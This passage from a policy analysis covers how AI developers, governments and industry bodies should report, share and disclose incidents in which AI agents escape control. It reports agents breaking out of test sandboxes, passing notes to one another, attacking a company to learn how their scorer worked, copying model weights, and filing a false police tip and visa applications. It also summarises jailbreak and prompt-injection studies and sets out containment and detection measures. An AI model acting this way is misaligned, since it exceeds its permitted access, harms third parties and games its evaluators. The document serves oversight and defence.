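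No American body has all the skill, power and independence from other government interests that the job requires. The best of the likely arrangements seems to be a civilian office that has a legal right to demand records and borrows technical staff from NIST's centre. This would be slower than giving everything to one agency, and the borrowed staff might be busy elsewhere during an emergency. But one office would decide who saw a report, and an outsider could hold it accountable for the decision.

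### The federal position in autumn 2026

In early September, the White House's new framework for overseeing powerful AI models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models caused before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House also planned to keep the framework private.

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the force said that notifying the government and repairing harm was "not optional" and a critical national security duty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI.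 Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the statement also told companies to cooperate with law enforcement and the affected institutions, but named no penalties for late reports. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the statement did not explain how the government would monitor compliance.

A task force's statement does not have the force of law. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against any wrongdoing. Those agencies would need to show that a company had broken an existing law. The FTC might have a deception case against a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, but a company would be harder to punish for silence alone if it had made no such promise.

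The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, the defence official who oversees research and engineering, in charge of developing ways for companies to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. These warnings could cover far more than the state laws do, since a jailbreak can be reportable before anyone has used it for harm. The task force also commissioned a report on risks including "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It did not discuss new laws or rules.

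The next day NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, three of which concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. A developer should first make any reports the law requires, including to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily send NIST's centre and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses.

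The practices leave out actions directed by an attacker, which TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga considers a blind spot. The exclusion is reasonable in a document about agents that act without instruction, but officials could miss a pattern if they collected reports only on such agents. Companies often won't know at first whether an attacker was involved. Hoefer notes that the Super Intelligence Force is looking at a wider range of incidents, so Michael's process could fill the gap. It could also leave companies unsure whether to notify the force, the three agencies or both.

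The force is considering making reporting compulsory. On 17 October, Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why, and said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. A requirement would not have to wait for Congress. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to order developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration could try a similar approach, which companies might challenge in court.

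The same officials who want candid reports are also organising enforcement. The Super Intelligence Force has a committee on law enforcement and responsibility under FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Unless someone limits sharing, a developer should assume that prosecutors may read whatever it sends to Michael.

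On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Trump's AI task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The article mentions no similar protection for AI developers. It adds that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

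The latest meeting, on 3 December, was with companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures could help companies detect incidents, but none of the milestones CNA lists involves reporting incidents to the government, and published accounts of the force's meetings give no reporting form or deadline.

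The force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president. MeriTalk counts from the force's creation, which makes them due on 1 February 2027. Gold counts from the adoption of the force's charter on 15 October, which would allow until 12 February. New York's reporting duty will have taken effect by either date. Until the force or Congress settles the federal rules, a developer that discovers a control incident below the states' threshold has a federal instruction to report it immediately, but no published procedure for doing so beyond the voluntary channels.

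## How lessons and fixes reach other developers

A weakness reported to the authority by one company may also exist in other developers' systems, but neither California nor the EU makes sure those developers hear about it. California's office has no clear authority to send a report to another developer, and GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies. They argue that once a report exists, most of the work of obtaining the information has been done, so it makes little sense to keep it within a state agency.

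### Why one company's failure matters to another

Frontier developers train and test their models in similar ways. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, and any company that scores its agents automatically may be teaching them the same habit. Developers also build their sandboxes partly from the same widely used software, so a flaw in one company's internal server may also exist at several others.

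The events of 2026 suggest that developers often share weaknesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all acknowledged breaches by their models. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Anthropic had mistakenly left its test environments connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of theirs. But the same simple check, trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before putting an agent there, could have helped both companies.

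Outside testers also connect developers, because the UK institute, METR and some commercial security firms each test models from more than one company. If a supplier misconfigures a test environment, every customer may get the same error, and one warning to the supplier could protect them all. National Law Review reports that the October federal practices advise sharing lessons with evaluation and infrastructure providers as well as developers.

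Attacks on models often work across companies too. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful requests written as poems on 25 models from nine providers. Twenty handwritten poems got unsafe answers 62% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 0% for one small OpenAI model to 100% for one Google model.

Attacks on AI agents can also work on more than one model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful attacks often worked on other models and other tasks. In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers hid instructions in material that the agents read. They succeeded against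 all 13 models, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model, and some strategies worked on several developers' models.

These studies show that a jailbreak found at one company is a good reason to check the others, but not to assume that they are all equally exposed. No one seems to have made comparable measurements of sandbox flaws, because outsiders can't inspect the sandboxes.

### From a report to a warning

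Suppose an authority with the legal power to warn other developers has finished investigating the agent that copied a model's weights to a rented server. It found that the agent relied on an old password and a lax network filter.

Ordinary cybersecurity already has an outline for handling incident reports. CISA (2025) published a voluntary process for information about AI security incidents. Its staff triage and analyse what they receive, add what they know from other sources and share the result more widely. CISA says the full playbook also sets out protections for the information.

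The authority would first judge whether other developers have the same weakness. For a jailbreak, technical staff could try the prompt on other companies' public models. They can't test a company's internal network that way, so they would have to ask the company. A neutral question, such as whether agents' passwords expire at the end of each job, would give away little if it leaked. The answers would also help the authority avoid sending every warning to every developer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that recipients struggle with information that lacks context or clear relevance to their decisions, and engineers who receive too many irrelevant warnings will stop reading them.

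Someone then has to remove the reporting company's identity and trade secrets. There are so few frontier developers that the date, the size of the model or the choice of cloud provider could identify the company even after its name is deleted. Recipients don't need these details, only the conditions that made the incident possible: a password that still worked after it was no longer needed and a filter that did not limit uploads.

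The company should have a day or two to check the draft for trade secrets, because officials may not recognise them. It should not be able to veto the lesson. Sometimes the lesson and the secret will be hard to separate. For example, if a valuable new training method had rewarded the agent for deleting logs, other developers would want to know about the method. The authority could describe only the kind of reward involved, but this would make the warning less useful.

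A description of what went wrong still leaves each recipient to work out what to do. The authority should therefore turn the finding into something an engineer can use within a day. For the stolen weights, it could provide:

- a test: try to upload a very large dummy file from an agent's environment
- a detection rule: alert someone when an agent's total uploads over a week exceed a set limit, which would also catch a series of small ones
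- a configuration change: make every password expire when its job ends.

Tests for jailbreaks need more care, because a developer given the jailbreak prompt could train its model to refuse that exact wording and pass without fixing the underlying weakness. The authority could give developers some examples and withhold a few variants for later testing.

The authority should also release the warning in stages. Makers of faulty software and developers that appear to have the weakness need the fullest version first. Other developers, evaluation suppliers and cloud providers can receive the test, the detection rule and the configuration change without the details of how the agent escaped. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how widely recipients may share a warning, from "red" (with nobody else) to "clear" (with anyone). The order might change in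 an emergency. If the stolen weights were running somewhere, cloud providers would need a description of them immediately, even before other developers had checked their passwords.

Recipients would then reply that they were unaffected, had fixed the weakness or were still working on it, and attach the test result. Without replies, the authority could not tell whether a developer had fixed the problem or had not even opened the message. The replies would also show how common the weakness was. If six of eight developers had it, a general security standard might be more useful than another warning. But developers may hesitate to admit a weakness to an official, and the Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a reporting duty, so the rules should state that a reply is not an incident report.

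Finally, the authority would publish what it safely could. Arnold and Llerena note that employees of OpenAI's competitors, academics and online sceptics asked many of the best early questions about the July breach. Officials could not have known in advance to consult all of them. A jailbreak that still works after the usual 90 days should probably stay private for longer. Future models may also learn from online descriptions of the traps meant to catch them, so the public version should omit details such as where developers hide decoy passwords.

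### A bulletin on the July breach

The published findings about Hugging Face would support a bulletin like the one outlined below. The outline is illustrative, but several of its measures, including single-use environments, a monitored gateway and decoys, appear in the October practices that National Law Review summarises.

| Part | Draft content |
|---|---|
| What happened | Agents in supposedly isolated tests left one another messages on an internal software server, reached the internet and broke into another company. Blocking one route and rebuilding the server did not stop them. |
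| Who should check | Anyone who runs agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially with safeguards switched off. |
| Test | With no agent present, try to reach an outside address from the sandbox. Then save a harmless file from one sandbox and try to open it from another. Both attempts should fail. |
| Configuration | Use each environment once. Let agents download approved software but not write to the server that supplies it. Send any permitted outside traffic through one monitored gateway. |
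| Detection | Alert a person if isolated agents touch the same file, gain administrator access or use a decoy password. Keep the logs where agents can't change them. |
| Scoring | Keep the scorer's code and passwords out of agents' reach, and investigate attempts to examine it. |
| Response | Pause all similar agents. Replace every password they could have reached, rebuild the environment and repeat the tests before restarting. |
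| Reply | Report the test results within 14 days, with a date for any unfinished repairs. |

The bulletin leaves out the software flaws the agents exploited, the agents' messages and their attack code, none of which a recipient needs for the tests.

Much of this is standard security advice that a good team would already know. The incident adds evidence that agents do these things in practice, and shows which signs people overlooked. Without it, few engineers would think to check whether two isolated agents can leave notes for each other.

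An authority could have sent a first version before all the facts were known. By late May, OpenAI staff had seen enough for the authority to send the test and most of the detection advice in June. It could not have sent the advice on scoring until August, when the agents' motive became clear.

### What an early warning is worth

A rough calculation shows when a warning is likely to do more good than harm. Suppose there are n other developers, each of which has the flaw with probability q, and that someone (or some agent) exploits an unrepaired flaw at a weekly rate r. If the warning leads these developers to repair it T weeks earlier than they otherwise would have, the number of incidents it prevents is about:

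n × q × (1 − e^(−rT))

The part in brackets is the chance that a vulnerable developer would have had an incident during those T weeks.

With invented figures of n = 8, q = 0.5, r = 0.02 and T = 10, the warning prevents 8 × 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 0.7 incidents.

A value of 0.5 for q is plausible for weak containment in general, since three of the five other members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google and Meta) have acknowledged breaches by their models. That value is probably too high for any particular hole in a sandbox. The value of r is a guess, and it strongly affects the result. Doubling r to 0.04 raises the result to about 1.3.

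The formula assumes that developers make the repair at once and that nobody leaks the warning. Suppose instead that repairs take two weeks, and that an immediate leak raises r from 0.02 to 0.3 because attackers now know what to look for. The developers would suffer about 4 × (1 − e^(−0.6)) = 1.8 incidents before they finished the repairs. That is about one more than the 0.7 they would have suffered over the whole ten weeks if the authority had said nothing, so the leak would make an otherwise useful warning harmful.

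In this example, the leak reverses the gain if it raises the weekly rate more than fivefold, to above 0.1. Faster repairs make a leak less dangerous because attackers have less time to use it.

When the authority decides whether to send the warning, it doesn't know whether the warning will leak. With the same figures and two-week repairs, sending it reduces the expected number of incidents if the chance of a leak is below about 34%. If repairs take eight weeks, as they might for a jailbreak that requires retraining a model, the chance must be below about 4%. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, the authority could send it to up to 42 recipients when repairs take two weeks, but to no more than four when they take eight.

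These numbers are too crude to base policy on, but they support treating different weaknesses differently. An authority can send a configuration change widely, but it should usually share a jailbreak with only a few developers until they can block it. The bulletin on the July breach would be fairly safe to send widely, since most outsiders can't get into a developer's sandbox to exploit what they read.

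### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Frontier developers already have a private channel for some of this information, under the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025. The Forum had earlier tried a simpler version, notifying researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

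The agreement covers three categories of information: vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data); threats; and "capabilities of concern", including the ability to act autonomously. No category is specifically for control incidents, though a report of an escaped agent could count as a vulnerability or a capability of concern.

The Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, responding to incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. A company that learns of a competitor's jailbreak may, for example, use it to generate training data that fixes the same weakness in its own model, but may not use it to make the model a better product. That limit would be hard to enforce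 because researchers who learn that a competitor's model has an unexpected ability can't forget it when they return to their other work.

The evidence of results comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update does not say how many warnings members sent, how quickly recipients acted or which weaknesses they fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether the channel has prevented anything.

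It is also unclear whether the channel carried any warning before the July breach. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications on the subject, the latest dated 12 May 2026, the same day an OpenAI agent left its first known note for other agents.

The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. As of June 2026 it still had only six members, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them. An authority could use the Forum to reach six important companies quickly, but would need another way to reach other developers.

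The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three members hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could make acting on warnings a condition of membership, but it is too early to know whether it will.

### The proposed federal centre

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Many American industries already have an ISAC, an organisation through which companies exchange information about cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, under the plan the Department of Homeland Security was to set up the AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

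Progress on the centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he did not know when the centre would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There is no sign that it has opened since. Meanwhile, the White House has given much of its work on AI incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, which does not include CISA. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could make it harder for the force to work with critical infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

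A new centre may not be necessary for every purpose. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing ISACs, of which IT-ISAC is one. That makes sense for hospitals and power companies facing attackers who use AI, since they already know their own ISACs. It would help frontier developers less, because their most worrying incidents in 2026 began with their own agents.

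The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse shares information about software flaws through a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle would suit the server software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. But nobody can patch an agent's tendency to attack scorers, so the clearinghouse would have little to distribute about that.

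An industry proposal fits control incidents better. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations associated with NVIDIA, published draft plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, which the exchange could turn into reusable tests, detection rules and configurations. No single company would control its findings. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the incident otherwise "never gets published". The proposal is close to the process described above, but reporting would be voluntary, so it would depend on companies being willing to share embarrassing findings.

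According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to set up a community for exchanging lessons about AI incidents and a separate group for organisations that develop highly capable agents, again without a deadline.

### Competition law

Companies may hesitate to tell each other about failures because exchanging commercially sensitive information with rivals can break competition law. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

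The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection when they exchange technical signs of an attack and defensive measures. Congress has kept the law in force through short extensions, the latest ending on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

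Even if Congress renews the Act, it will fit some AI incidents poorly. It would cover the technical traces of the agents' attack on Hugging Face more clearly than an explanation of why the agents tried to trick a scorer. Other protections have weakened too. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that a new federal council for infrastructure companies lacks its predecessor's liability protections, which had let executives discuss incidents without worrying about competition law.

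Sending warnings through a public authority avoids much of the antitrust risk. Developers would not need to talk to each other, and the authority could keep prices, customers and release dates out of the warnings. Removing developers' identities also helps, because news that a particular rival's agents had escaped might reveal that its next model would be late. But developers that wanted to respond to a warning by jointly delaying their models would need separate legal advice, and perhaps a new law.

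It is not always clear whether sharing information serves security or commercial advantage. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have used the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the output of American ones. American developers say the copies may lack safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but the copying also costs them billions of dollars a year, by one official American estimate. An authority that distributed such information could end up helping some companies against others.

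### Free riding

A developer could save money by doing little testing of its own and waiting for warnings about other developers' failures. In a voluntary system this is a serious problem, because the companies that contribute most may stop contributing. It matters less if the law requires them to report, because the authority already has the information and can give it to one more developer without taking anything from the others.

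Refusing to warn developers that contribute nothing would also put third parties at risk. If an unwarned developer's agents escape, the victim may be a company like Hugging Face, which had no say in how much testing the developer did. It would be better to require every recipient of a warning to run the test, reply and repair what it finds. Some free riding would remain, because a developer could still neglect weaknesses that nobody else had discovered. Minimum testing requirements would address that more directly than withholding warnings.

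### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Small developers have the strongest case for receiving a ready-made test, because they have the fewest people to develop one. They may also have the weakest security, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But excluding them does not protect them if another recipient leaks the warning. Suppose there are 20 small developers with the same figures as before, so ten of them have the flaw. With no warning and no leak, they would have about 1.8 incidents in ten weeks. If only the large developers receive a warning, and a leak raises r to 0.3, the small ones would have about 9.5. The authority should at least have a simple version ready to send them as soon as a leak occurs.

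The United States benefits when foreign developers secure their sandboxes, because an agent that escapes in another country can attack an American company just as easily as one that escapes in California. Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing selected information with close allies, and note that Britain's AI Security Institute could contribute expertise.

China is a special case because of its 48-hour rule. A Chinese company that received a warning about an unpatched flaw in its own network product would have to pass it to a ministry, and from there it could reach an intelligence service. The authority could therefore wait to send Chinese companies such a warning until the makers of the affected software had released a fix. It could send something like the bulletin on the July breach right away, since that bulletin tells developers how to contain their agents and includes nothing that would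 help a hacker.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, can use warnings about sandboxes and passwords as well as other developers can. Warnings about jailbreaks are less useful to them after a release, because they can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards anyway. Such a warning might still help companies that host the model to screen requests. It is most useful to the developer shortly before a release, when the developer can still retrain the model or withhold the weights.

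## How affected parties are told

Warning other developers does not help the people an incident has already affected. Suppose that on 1 March, an agent being tested by a developer gets into the booking system of an unconnected medical clinic. The agent copies 2,000 appointment records and moves two patients' appointments. The developer finds out on 1 May while reading old logs. The clinic, its patients and the public all have some claim to know what happened, but they need different information.

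### What each audience needs

To find traces of the agent in its own systems, the clinic needs the exact times of the activity, the network addresses the agent came from, the account it used and the files it opened. It also needs to know how the agent got in, because the way in may still be open.

Patients need to know which of their records the agent copied, who has the copy now and whether they should do anything. The two whose appointments moved need a phone call, since one of them might have missed a scan by May.

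The public needs to know what kind of system caused the incident, how long it took anyone to notice and what the developer has changed. Voters, customers and other clinics can act on this information without knowing the name of the clinic involved.

An agent can also affect an organisation without breaking into anything. The tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police arrived through a public web form, as a resident's tip would. The police needed its wording and arrival time to find it and mark it as false. The people with the most at stake were the murder victim's family and anyone who fit the description in the tip.

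### What existing law requires

All 50 states have breach laws that apply when certain kinds of personal information leak, though the details differ. CNA notes that some federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance, but there is no general federal requirement. Breach laws appear to have reduced identity theft, so they are a reasonable place to start. Their weakness here is that they mostly bind the organisation whose records leaked, which in the invented case means the clinic would have to write to its patients. They place few duties on the intruder, because intruders don't normally come forward.

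The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has much the same gap. It has given the organisation in charge of the data 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the affected individuals without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline and a higher threshold for telling the regulator. The GDPR counts altered data as a breach, so a European clinic would have to consider the moved appointments as well as the copied records. But the clinic's deadline would start only when it became aware of the breach. If the developer waited until June to tell the clinic, patients would hear three months late even if the clinic obeyed the law.

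To protect investors, securities law requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to them. The company must also describe the likely effect on its finances. The rule covers damage to the company's own systems and information, so an agent's break-in to someone else's systems may not count. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, according to a caption in Hoefer's article. Even if the rule had applied to it in the summer, one false police tip would hardly have been material to a company of its size.

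The false tip seems to fall outside all these laws because the police found no unauthorised access to their systems and no compromised data. The criminal law on false reports doesn't seem to apply either. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania's version applies to "a person" who knowingly misleads the police. A model isn't a person in law, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. An incomplete visa application, or a break-in that exposes only government statistics, would also fall outside the breach laws because neither leaks personal information.

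### Three clocks

Hoefer finds at least three dates to track in the Philadelphia case. For each case, the table gives the three that matter most to a victim: when the event happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told the affected party. All dates are from 2026, and the table gives a range where only the month is public.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Event to notice |
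|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| First US visa application (Anthropic) | May | Unclear | 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
| Other 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August | Unclear | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got round the restrictions on a portal of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", and that it had found no evidence that they reached patient records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, was slightly more cautious,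 saying that nobody is believed to have lost personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The August detection date is the least certain in the table. It comes from an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, which says that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its models' behaviour. If the account is right, OpenAI told Australia between 10 and 40 days after finding the breach.

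The notice went to the general email address of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Albanese called this unacceptable, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*. The same article says the agent's activity may have affected three other government health websites. Albanese did not announce the breach until 23 September. The government may have caused some of that delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra. The government had also failed to detect the intrusion, and its investigation will examine why.

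The Philadelphia case is better documented because the police published the dates. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model told the police it had seen someone matching a description near the street named on their page. A spam filter caught the message, and no homicide investigator saw it.

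Only nine of the 81 days in Philadelphia came after Anthropic detected the tip, so telling the police that same day would have shortened the wait by 11%. In the Australian Medicare case, same-day notice would have shortened it by between 12% and 48%. A deadline for notice would therefore probably have helped Australia more than Philadelphia.

Details can remain uncertain even after a case is disclosed, as with the dates of the visa applications. The State Department counted 20, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. That is probably a mistake, because MeriTalk, relaying The New York Times, also places all 20 between May and August 2026. If the 2025 date were correct, the department would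 have waited more than 13 months to be told about those 19.

Anthropic says it found most of its cases through a review of transcripts that began in July, so the August applications were submitted while the review was under way. The review had started with cybersecurity tests, which have little in common with filling in a government form. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

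Hugging Face had noticed the July break-in itself, but Services Australia and the Philadelphia police didn't know there was anything to ask about.

Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did so, on 10 September it still had its records from 12 June onwards, including those of the breach. If nobody had opened the email until 17 September, the records of 18 June would have been gone. Under the same 90-day limit, the log entry for the May visa application would have been deleted weeks before Anthropic reported it.

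### Giving notice

The developer first has to work out whom its agents affected. In the clinic's case, it could list every outside address its agents contacted, remove those the test allowed, and sort the rest by what the agents did there. Reading a public page usually affects nobody. A person needs to review the cases where an agent logged in, got around a restriction, changed something or submitted a form, because those actions might have affected someone.

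A developer's search of its logs can miss victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three break-ins that the company had found by scanning its test transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a batch of transcripts that the scan had left out. According to SecurityWeek, this batch contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company could not have notified that victim until at least six months after the break-in. Developers therefore need an inventory of their logs before they search them, and someone outside the team should check that it is complete.

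The developer should then tell the clinic at once, without waiting to confirm that the agent did any harm. A developer often can't judge harm from its own records. Anthropic could see from its transcript that the model had submitted a tip, but only the police could say whether detectives had acted on it. The developer and the affected party may also disagree about what counts as serious. Anthropic said its incidents had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the delay "unacceptable".

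A useful notice to the clinic could be quite short:

- **What happened:** On 1 March, between 02:10 and 03:45 UTC, an agent we were testing logged in to your booking server with a password it had found online. Nobody told it to.
- **What it did:** It copied 2,000 appointment records and moved two appointments. The booking references are attached.
- **What to check:** The attached list gives the agent's network addresses, the account it used, every file it opened and every password it saw.
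- **What to do now:** Save your logs before they expire, disable the account and telephone the two patients. We have not tested whether the password still works.
- **The copied records:** We have locked them away from our staff and models, and will delete them when you and the authorities agree.
- **Contact:** An engineer is available on this number day and night. You can confirm that this message is genuine by giving the authority our case number.

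The last item matters because an unexpected email from an AI company admitting that it hacked the recipient looks like a scam. The developer should also telephone, use the organisation's published security contact if it has one, and keep trying until a person acknowledges the message, rather than leaving it in a general inbox.

The clinic should hear before the public does, so it can close the way in and prepare its staff for calls from worried patients. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on a Wednesday and the State Department on Thursday, then published its report on Friday. The police knew that publication was coming, but one or two days is very little time for a large organisation to respond. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have scheduled the notices around its publication date, though it could have spent the nine days checking what had happened. A better rule would be for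 the developer to tell each victim as soon as it has identified them, and to publish once the victim has had a few days to make repairs, without giving the victim a veto over publication.

Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force said officials had told Anthropic to assist the affected organisations and patch their systems. But a clinic might reasonably not want the company whose agent broke in to work on its server, so the developer should offer to pay for an outside firm. The Mitiga executive notes that under the October federal practices, a developer should revoke only the credentials it controls, so the clinic would have to cancel its own passwords and access tokens. It would also have to look for anything the agent had left behind, such as a newly authorised app or a note for other agents.

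Some delays are justified. American breach laws commonly let the police ask for a delay to protect an investigation, and publishing details of an unpatched flaw could invite more attacks. The risk of attacks justifies delaying the public account, but not the private warning to the clinic. A developer that hasn't finished investigating should send a short notice first, and embarrassment doesn't justify any delay. The GDPR requires an organisation that misses its 72-hour deadline to explain why. The same rule would work here, with the developer giving the authority a written reason and an expiry date for each delay.

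### Who should give notice

The developer usually knows most about what its agent did, so it can give the fastest and most useful warning, but it also has reasons to play the incident down. An authority would be more credible and would probably have better contacts, especially in other governments. However, it would first have to receive and understand the report, and California's office may not be free to pass the report on.

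The developer could notify the victim organisation directly and send the authority a copy. If nobody at the organisation replied within 48 hours, the authority would take over. It would also compare the copies with the developer's incident report to see whether the developer had left anyone out. The authority wouldn't need many staff for this, since the developer would still do most of the work.

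Individuals should normally hear from the organisation they already deal with. Patients will recognise their clinic's name, and the clinic has their current addresses. The developer might also have those addresses in the records its agent copied, but using them to contact patients would be a further use of data it should never have had. The developer could write the technical part of the letter and pay for the postage and the telephone line. If the clinic refused to tell its patients, the authority or the data protection regulator could intervene.

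The developer should publish the account of an incident, and the authority should be able to correct it. Anthropic's public report did not name the agency whose form its model had submitted, according to PJ Media, and the State Department provided the number of visa applications. Leaving out a victim's name can be considerate, especially if the victim is a small company with a security hole. The case for naming a government agency is stronger, because citizens have an interest in how well it protects its systems.

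Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the model, another builds an agent with it and a third runs the test. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants wanted stronger contract terms on notifying others of incidents. Such terms would help a company that buys an agent, but a law would have to cover the Philadelphia police, who had no contract with Anthropic.

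### Unknown victims and untraceable agents

Sometimes the developer can't tell from the logs who the victim was. An agent may have entered a rented server known only by a network address, which the cloud provider has since given to another customer. The developer should then ask the provider to pass on the warning, because it may have records of who was renting the server that day. If that fails, the developer can publish the times and technical traces so that organisations can search their own logs.

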